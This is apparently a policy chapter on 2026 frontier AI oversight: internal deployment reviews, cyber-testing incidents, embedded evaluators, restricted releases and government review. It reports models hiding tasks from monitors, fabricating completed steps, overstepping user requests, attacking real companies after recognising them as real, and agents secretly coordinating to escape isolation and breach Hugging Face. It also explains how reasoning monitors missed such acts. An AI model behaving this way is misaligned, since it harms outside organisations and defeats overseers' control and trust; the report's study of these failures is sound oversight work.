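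During those 24 hours, only a small group had access to the model. Specialists in alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), security and the inner workings of models ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's staff, checked whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities and tried to get it to steal its own weights. Research leaders then considered a single recommendation based on all the results.

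The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, and staff got access on 24 February 2026. However, the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes made up steps and claimed to have carried them out.

Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them involving early versions. One version published internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. When a researcher asked another version to stop one evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations belonging to every user. Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first deployed them internally, and that the review missed the most worrying behaviour.

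Rare behaviour is hard to find in a day. Anthropic's monitoring later found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. If the true rate was 1 in 10,000, reviewers who examined 5,000 responses would have had a 61% chance of seeing no attempts. At that rate, a company generating a million responses a day would have about 100 attempts among them. The worst behaviour also tended to appear in long sessions on networked computers, which Anthropic had difficulty imitating in its automated tests.

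The review was still close to an admission decision, because it had a trigger, evidence and a defined use that stayed blocked until someone approved it. Anthropic does not name the approver or say what result would have kept the use blocked. It plans to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals and more realistic tests.

### How a test became a deployment

Anthropic also tests whether its models can carry out cyberattacks. In a typical exercise, a model must break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside company, built some of these exercises. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards of released versions, since the aim was to measure what they could do.

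Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added a fourth in its later alignment assessment.

| Model | Consequence | What the model did about signs that its target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside organisations' systems | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
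| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached a real company's data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

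Anthropic had decided to run a test in a sealed environment, but a misconfiguration left the connection open, and the test instructions led Claude to attack real companies. The test had become a deployment that nobody had decided on. The earliest case dates from January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either.

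A trial run would probably not have revealed the danger, since Anthropic's first search found only six harmful runs among 141,006. But an engineer could have discovered the open connection before the first run by trying to reach an outside website. Checking the conditions an approval depends on can be much easier than waiting for a rare failure.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it now asks outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to make this check before every evaluation. It also asks them to confirm that the task has a solution, state which systems are off limits, and monitor each run with a program that can end it. Anthropic paused these evaluations until the new practices were in place.

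The open connection explained only part of what happened. In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, partly because the models had written in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. It then re-ran parts of the incidents, changing the evidence about whether the systems were real. Mythos 5 continued its attack even when that evidence was made clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task.

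In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. One new type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

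Other developers had similar incidents. OpenAI disclosed that its models had also reached the public internet through a misconfigured environment at Irregular. CNN reported in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, that a Meta model had entered a real company's systems. The Indian Express reported in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, that Google's model had entered the systems of three companies. Meta and Google confirmed the intrusions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access, so checking that the connection was closed would not have prevented them.

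### The OpenAI and Hugging Face case

In OpenAI's most serious incident, the models opened the connection themselves, exploiting previously unknown flaws to get out of an isolated environment that OpenAI had tested. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company did not intend to release was mainly responsible. A review at public release would therefore never have examined it.

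The model ran as many separate agents, which found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal server. They were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. In July the agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

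In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the shared server. Security staff repaired it, and cybersecurity tests resumed. The restart could have been a point to decide whether to continue the tests, but the leaders handling the repair lacked evidence that their colleagues had seen weeks earlier. They did not know about the agents' message board or understand what the communication meant. A security alert exposed the activity on 19 July, about a week after the main intrusion into Hugging Face.

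OpenAI monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents but not of the models in these tests. Its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. In a later test, ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software cut the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But a company that wants to measure a model's full abilities sometimes has to turn such protections off, and it then needs stronger isolation and monitoring.

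OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates its stronger models with tools. It has also written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Evaluators inside the companies

After the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation but said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Outsiders investigated both OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published a report on the OpenAI models' behaviour on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Anthropic gave METR wide access to transcripts and let Anthropic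 employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. That agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

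In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay could matter a lot for internal models, because if a report appears three months late, staff may already have replaced the model with a stronger one.

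Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Those examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR can only report what it finds. Executives still make the final deployment decision under both companies' frameworks. An embedded evaluator can make it harder for them to ignore evidence, but only if someone outside the executive team reads the report in time to act.

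Redactions also need a check. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers who conduct formal outside reviews of its Risk Reports say publicly whether they agree with the redactions and whether the redacted material affects any disagreement with the company. Readers then at least know when the missing text matters, and they would benefit from the same information in reports by embedded evaluators.

### The cost to safety research

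Gates on internal use also slow down safety research. Researchers can't study a new model's behaviour without access to it, and a small group of testers will not try everything that a whole company would. Anthropic learned about Mythos Preview's worst behaviour from monitored internal use, not from the 24-hour review. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, and restored limited access.

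That is an argument against keeping a model from everyone until it seems safe, but it doesn't justify giving every agent access to everything. A company can admit internal use one purpose at a time, much as Stix and colleagues propose with their tiers of access. A hypothetical company might use these conditions:

| Purpose | What the model can reach | Condition for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Isolated computers with no company credentials | Staff have checked the isolation, and a live monitor can end the run |
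| Suggesting code | The code relevant to the task | An engineer reviews every change |
| Working alone on company systems | Only the accounts the task needs | The model has passed an alignment review and a period of monitored use |
| Helping to train its successor | Training data and the code for safety tests | A named executive approves after reading an outside evaluator's report |

Under this scheme, safety researchers could start using a model on the first day, while the uses that could do the most damage would wait. Anthropic adopted a version of this distinction in November 2026, when it said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. A short wait would also take up little of the time a model spends in internal use. A 24-hour review would have taken about half a percent of the six months that OpenAI had GPT-4 before releasing it.

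However, the purpose alone is a poor guide to the danger. The summer's incidents happened during safety testing, which is probably the first use a company would approve. The conditions therefore have to depend on what the model could reach if the isolation failed and which safeguards the testers have switched off.

Employees also expand what they use an agent for. An engineer who finds that an agent suggests good code may let it install the code too, and then give it a password so that it can work overnight. The company can prevent this by issuing separate credentials for each approved purpose, so that an agent approved only to suggest code can't start a training run, even if an employee asks it to.

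## Release to vetted users only, and models held back, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would withhold its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because the model was so good at hacking. It gave about 50 organisations access so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. In June the public got a version with stronger filters. By the end of November Anthropic was holding models back again, and OpenAI had proposed limits for the whole industry.

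### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic was particularly worried about its ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, the programming mistakes that let an attacker break in. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), only the best human hackers could still beat AI at this. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, reported that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Digital Applied (2026) adds that the UK AI Security Institute confirmed Mythos could take over an entire simulated network, though real networks often have further protections.

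An attacker can use a software flaw as soon as they find it, but a defender has to fix the program, test the fix and get it onto customers' machines. If everyone received Anthropic's Mythos model on the same day, attackers would be ready first. Anthropic therefore wanted software makers to try the model on their own products before anyone else had it, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported.

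A temporary hold suited Mythos better than it had suited GPT-2, because vendors could use the time to fix software. They could not have used the GPT-2 hold to make the public less susceptible to fake text.

Anthropic called the project Glasswing. It started with the Linux Foundation, the bank JPMorganChase and nine technology companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also published a 244-page system card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was its first for a model it was not selling, and it announced no plan to sell the model. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations.

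A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and kept a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, for approved users, according to mythos.one's *Claude Mythos Release Date and What We Know So Far*. The public hold had lasted nine weeks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts it at about four months, counting from February, when the company first had models of this class. His figure overstates the hold, because a company needs some of that time to test any model.

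Amodei says that general release came once stronger cyber safeguards were in place. His condition therefore concerned Anthropic's filters, not how much of the world's software the partners had repaired. That is defensible if the filters work, because the public then never gets the dangerous ability. But outsiders had little warning that Anthropic was about to meet the condition. On 4 June, Digital Applied was still reporting that the company lacked the safeguards for general release. The US government then took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh (2026), *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*.

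### How an applicant gets access

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes for vetted security professionals, which apply Shevlane's idea of structured access customer by customer. A security-testing company that wants to use OpenAI's strongest models starts with *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for a programme that OpenAI also calls Trusted Access for Cyber. On the form, the company states who it is, whether it works for a government and its intended professional use. Individual applicants must pass a government ID check and "know your customer" checks like those that banks run, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

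OpenAI may then ask about the company's security skills, the defensive work it wants to do and the account it will use. Approval is not automatic, and the access OpenAI grants depends on the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. OpenAI's terms for participants refer to the applicant's answers and attestations, so a false answer would presumably breach those terms. Once the company has access, it must use it only within the approved scope and answer any further questions.

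If the company went to Anthropic instead, it would apply for one of three tiers that Anthropic introduced on 6 October 2026 in an expanded Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic said it would move existing Glasswing members into the Specialized Access tier. Every tier includes Anthropic's most capable models, among them Mythos 5.1, so the tiers presumably differ in what users may do with a model. The programme also offers "reduced blocking classifiers", meaning filters that block fewer requests than usual.

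| Step | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Anonymous users, and banned ones who return under an invented name | Real people with clean records and bad intentions |
| Approved purpose | Applicants with no plausible defensive work | Approved users who do something else |
| Tiers | Users getting more freedom than their work needs | Misuse in the highest tier |
| Relaxed filters | Refusals that obstruct defensive work | Harm that the normal filters would have prevented |
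| Secure login | Thieves who have only a password | Thieves who control a computer where the user is already logged in |
| Logging | Long campaigns that a reviewer can recognise | Brief misuse, and attacks that look like ordinary testing |
| Withdrawal | Further use | Flaws and attack programs that the user has already saved |

Purpose is the hardest of these to check. Breaking into a hospital's server is a crime unless the hospital hired someone to test it, and the request to the model reads the same either way. A reviewer could ask to see the contract, but couldn't do that for every request. Some approved users also have more than one purpose. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) records that the National Security Agency was using Mythos. The agency both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones.

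Relaxed filters make an approved account more valuable to steal. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a secret that stays inside a physical device. A thief can no longer get in by tricking a member into typing a password on a fake website. Members who don't comply can still use ChatGPT, but only with the standard level of access.

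Checks on an organisation can also miss the people inside it. When OpenAI began verifying its customers' identities in 2025, an analyst told IT Brew (2025) that the check covered organisations, not individual users. The approved hospital tester might lend its account to a freelancer unknown to OpenAI. Users may also get access through resellers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced access through Amazon's cloud, and Google Cloud offered a private preview to selected customers. The developer may never meet the user, so each company between them has to apply the checks as strictly as the developer would.

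Vetting also turns away honest people. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people apply, 100 of them are attackers, and the reviewers reject 90% of the attackers and 10% of everyone else. They keep out 90 attackers and 990 honest applicants, or 11 for each attacker. The ten attackers they admit get weaker filters than the public does. OpenAI says it does not expect its measures to prevent all misuse and relies on its other safeguards as well.

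Biologists face a similar problem. Amodei says Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point. He also says Anthropic has blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. Vetting would let a vaccine laboratory past the filters, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts limiting access to trustworthy users as a safeguard. But a mistaken approval could do more damage in biology, because a software company can release a fix within days of learning about a flaw, while a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and give to people. It would be sensible to approve biologists for narrower purposes than security testers.

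### Strangers on the first day

A small group in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, gained unauthorized access to Mythos on 7 April, the first day of its release to vetted users, by guessing the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for a contractor of Anthropic. The group based its guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg.

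The group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks, but it reportedly still had access more than two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a contractor's systems, and it found no evidence that its own core systems were affected. The wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the intrusion from outside, although it may have known more than it said.

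Anthropic had chosen its 50 partners carefully, but an intruder could get in through a contractor's systems without any partner misbehaving, and knowing the address was apparently a large part of what the intruder needed. Guessing the address would have been useless if the server had required an approved user's credentials with every request. Anthropic could also have compared the accounts using Mythos each day with the accounts it had approved, which would have taken little work with only 50 partners.

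The intruders seem to have been curious rather than malicious, so they probably did little practical damage. The intrusion was still a bad result, because the access restriction existed only to keep attackers out for a few months. These intruders told a journalist, which a more serious intruder would have had no reason to do.

### What the head start achieved

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 2 June, or about 200 per partner in eight weeks. This is strong evidence that Mythos was useful to defenders and that attackers could also have used it to find many flaws.

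The figure counts flaws that partners found, and a flaw is dangerous until someone fixes it. A partner that had 200 serious flaws and could fix ten a week would need 20 weeks to fix them all. On 9 June, nine weeks after the launch, 110 would still be open. Customers who are slow to install the fixes would be exposed for longer. A second article in Fortune (2026) argues that AI now finds and exploits flaws so quickly that defenders may be left exposed.

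It is also hard to know what would have happened without the project. The partners might have found some of the same flaws with older models or ordinary tools, and attackers might never have discovered others. A fairer measure would compare how many flaws the partners and similar companies outside the project fixed before an attacker used them.

The 150 organisations that joined in June got access a week before the general release, compared with nine weeks for the launch partners. The difference mattered less because Fable 5 had filters, so attackers who signed up for it did not get everything Mythos could do. If the filters worked, the newcomers kept their head start after 9 June.

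Holding a model back is useful only until another developer offers the same ability. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Defenders therefore had about six months from Mythos's launch to prepare, regardless of how long Anthropic might have preferred to wait. Amodei says that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. A developer needs such a lead to give defenders a head start, and the next lead may be shorter.

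### Who gets protected first

Anthropic decided which companies could look for their own flaws before attackers did. There is a good case for its choices. A fix to Windows, the iPhone or Linux protects hundreds of millions of people who aren't part of Glasswing, and a small company can't do much with a list of flaws in software it didn't write. One participant quoted by ASIS, a security trade publication, welcomed the chance to evaluate new AI tools for protecting critical infrastructure.

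But several of the partners compete with companies that were left out. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against hacking, so early access to Mythos could help them win customers from rivals. AWS, Google and Microsoft use security as a selling point for their cloud services. Tech Jacks Solutions asked who governs a coalition whose members all compete commercially. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because the partners are large customers or potential ones.

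A regional hospital that runs old, specialised software benefits little from fixes to Windows. Its supplier may be too small to be on any developer's list of vetted users. If attackers turn to easier targets as big companies improve their security, the hospital could be worse off than before.

Releasing the model to everyone at once would not have been fairer to the hospital, because its attackers would also have gained a better tool. It makes more sense to change how places are allocated. Anthropic could publish its criteria, reserve some places for the suppliers of hospitals and water companies, and let someone else choose part of the list. In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a neutral board to choose early users. Such a board would need to be quick, because taking a month to choose the members would have used up nearly half of the nine weeks.

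### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was holding models back at several points in their development. He rejected a full stop to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argued that companies needed to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely.

Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable ones. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that this had delayed some launches. Anthropic had also restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. As with Mythos, general release depends on the classifiers. If Anthropic published the score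 they have to reach, outsiders could tell whether a later launch followed better classifiers or a competitor's announcement.

The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. It addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human involvement. The review that missed Mythos Preview's worst behaviour lasted one day, so two weeks should help the reviewers. Anthropic will have to decide which projects count as capabilities research, though, because a tool that finds errors in training code can be equally useful to a safety team and a capabilities team.

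Finally, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks is a lot when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

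One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether this was a real pause or a normal gap between training runs. The question had some basis, because charts that Anthropic released four days later show three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The November model scored well above Anthropic's strongest released model, so the company had plenty to work on during the delay. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Misleading Anthropic's new investors would also be risky, since the company had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

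Those investors did not seem to think the measures were expensive. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The investors may have thought that careful companies do better in the long run, or that the delay would cost very little.

### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the delays with its model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic stopped one training run, but its staff can keep improving their methods with the models they have, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they learn by then.

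The 14-day wait has a larger effect, provided Anthropic applies it to every model while AI research becomes automated. Lifland puts the median delay at about two weeks for AI that can fully automate AI research and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and estimated a 37-day delay for superintelligence, so the two estimates don't independently confirm each other. Both are wrong if the model is wrong about how much new AI speeds up research.

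A longer wait also adds less delay than one might expect, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait, the lower end of the range that Amodei wants in law, would delay superintelligence by 126 days. That is only about 2.1 times the length of a single wait, even though the wait would apply to each of several generations of models. For a 14-day wait, the total delay is about 2.6 times as long as the wait.

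The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. He assumes six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days at most. That is enough time to repair a monitoring system, but nobody has shown that it is enough to solve alignment.

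Amodei also hopes that competitors will copy Anthropic. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in it. If every leading developer adopted the 14-day wait, none would lose ground to the others. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that the effect is real but points out that Anthropic's success also pushes rivals to build superintelligence faster. Mowshowitz considers that a bad trade if the practices they copy are still inadequate.

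### OpenAI's proposed limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits, applied to all developers at once, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a statement that Landymore (2026) quotes in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve.

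Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure such limits. Developers would agree not to pass a certain level of perplexity, combined with other measurements, until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to the monitors that now read a model's reasoning.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The model reads text in pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The average loss over a long text is the log-perplexity, and e raised to that average is the perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

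Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but he doesn't know what they will be. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity on OpenAI's measure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Models would have taken 11 months to cross that range at the old rate but would take about seven weeks at the new one, which leaves little time to negotiate a limit after someone has reached that range.

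Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's figures and offering to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Developers could easily game it. A limit on pretraining would also push them to do more reinforcement learning instead. That shift could itself be harmful, because rewarding success can teach a model to finish a task by forbidden means, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did in the summer.

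To game the perplexity limit, a developer would make a model look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

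Even honest developers would get figures they can't compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1 in 16. If one model splits the word into two equally predictable tokens, its log-perplexity is ln 4, or 1.39. If the other splits it into four, its log-perplexity is ln 2, or 0.69, and it appears to have entered Pachocki's range even though the two models are equally able. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would solve this, as long as everyone used the same text. OpenAI's current figures come from its own code, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared set of text fairly easily.

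Limits on computing power are easier to compare, but a developer with efficient methods can train a leading model without reaching them. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train. California's SB 53 uses that number to decide which models it covers. A perplexity limit would reflect the improvement that efficient methods produce.

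A perplexity limit would not stop developers from discovering better methods and saving them up. If a developer then broke the agreement, or someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump quickly. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research into such methods. They support Pachocki's proposal even without this restriction, provided that a reasonable third party judges whether developers comply, and they note that he did not name one. Without a third party, each developer would decide for itself whether its model had reached the limit and whether its monitoring was good enough to continue.

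## Government review before release, 2026

Until 2026, American AI companies mostly decided for themselves when to release a model and to whom. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary government review of models with strong hacking abilities. Later that month, his administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to customers that officials had approved. In September, six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. Neither the order nor the accord lets a reviewer stop a launch, and a bill to make review mandatory failed in the Senate the day the accord was signed.

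### Executive Order 14409

The government had tested some models before. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those agreements did not cover other developers or provide for publishing the results. The new order gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA).

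Suppose a company is developing a model that finds software flaws unusually well. Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the company can ask the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using classified tests and after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The company and the government choose those partners together, and the partners use their early access to protect critical infrastructure.

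| Question | Answer under the order |
|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability |
| Who decides whether a model is covered? | The director of the NSA |
| How long does the government have? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Must a company take part? | No |
| Can a bad result stop a release? | No, because the order authorises no mandatory licence, preclearance or permit |
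| What if the government does not finish in time? | The company may go ahead |

An earlier draft of the executive order asked for up to 90 days of government review. Industry representatives argued that this would slow product releases, and the final order reduced it to 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. But the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the public may wait much longer. If the partners then had it to themselves for nine weeks, as Anthropic's launch partners did with Mythos, the public would get it 93 days after the government did.

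The review covers only cyber abilities. A model could help a novice make a biological weapon without coming near the NSA's threshold, although OpenAI and Anthropic both treat that ability as a reason for stronger safeguards. The review also applies only to models that a developer plans to release. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so no 30-day review would have started.

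The Congressional Research Service lists other ways the government could miss a dangerous model. A major developer may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the problem. Federal systems would also hold sensitive details about many companies' models, which could attract attackers.

The order deals more directly with fixing software flaws. The Treasury has to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to confirm flaws, decide which to fix first and help distribute the fixes. Officials also have to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic's named launch partners for Mythos included no organisations of that kind. The order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its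 2027 budget.

The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the voluntary arrangements could become requirements in practice, and something like that happened within weeks.

### GPT-5.6, one customer at a time

On 24 June Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". The request came out of conversations with the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

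The government treated Anthropic more harshly that summer, requiring it to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities after customers had started using it. Restricting a model before launch does less damage because no one has built a business on it yet.

Still, the request to OpenAI lacked most elements of an admission decision. In describing the request, Altman did not identify the official who would approve customers, the criteria for choosing them or the evidence that would end the preview. The framework the order called for was not due until 1 August. The title of Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein's Lawfare analysis of the order, "AI Governance by Phone Call" (noted in Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*), fits the GPT-5.6 request even better than it fits the order.

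Approving customers also takes far more work than approving a model. If one official needs two hours to review a customer, ten officials can clear 40 in an eight-hour day, and 10,000 applicants would take them 250 working days, or about a year. The method suits a short preview, but before the public gets the model, officials must either judge the model itself or let the company launch it without doing so.

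### The July dispute over who chose

CNBC reported on 17 July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now required government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

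Both accounts may be accurate, since a company could be free to stay out of the programme but unable to choose its own customers once it had joined. What Altman told his staff in June supports CNBC's sources on the choice of customers. Executives may still doubt that they are free to stay out, because the government has already made Anthropic suspend a model.

The order has companies "collaborate" with the government to select partners but doesn't say who decides if they disagree. For example, Anthropic might want to admit a small supplier of hospital software while officials prefer a defence contractor. If Anthropic can admit the supplier anyway, the officials are only advisers. Otherwise they are in effect licensing the model's distribution, and the order does not authorise a mandatory licence for that.

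### A rulebook the public cannot read

On 4 August the White House went over its review framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so only a select group of companies would know the details. Smaller developers objected. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) cites critics who warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee AI, "where it can be seen and questioned".

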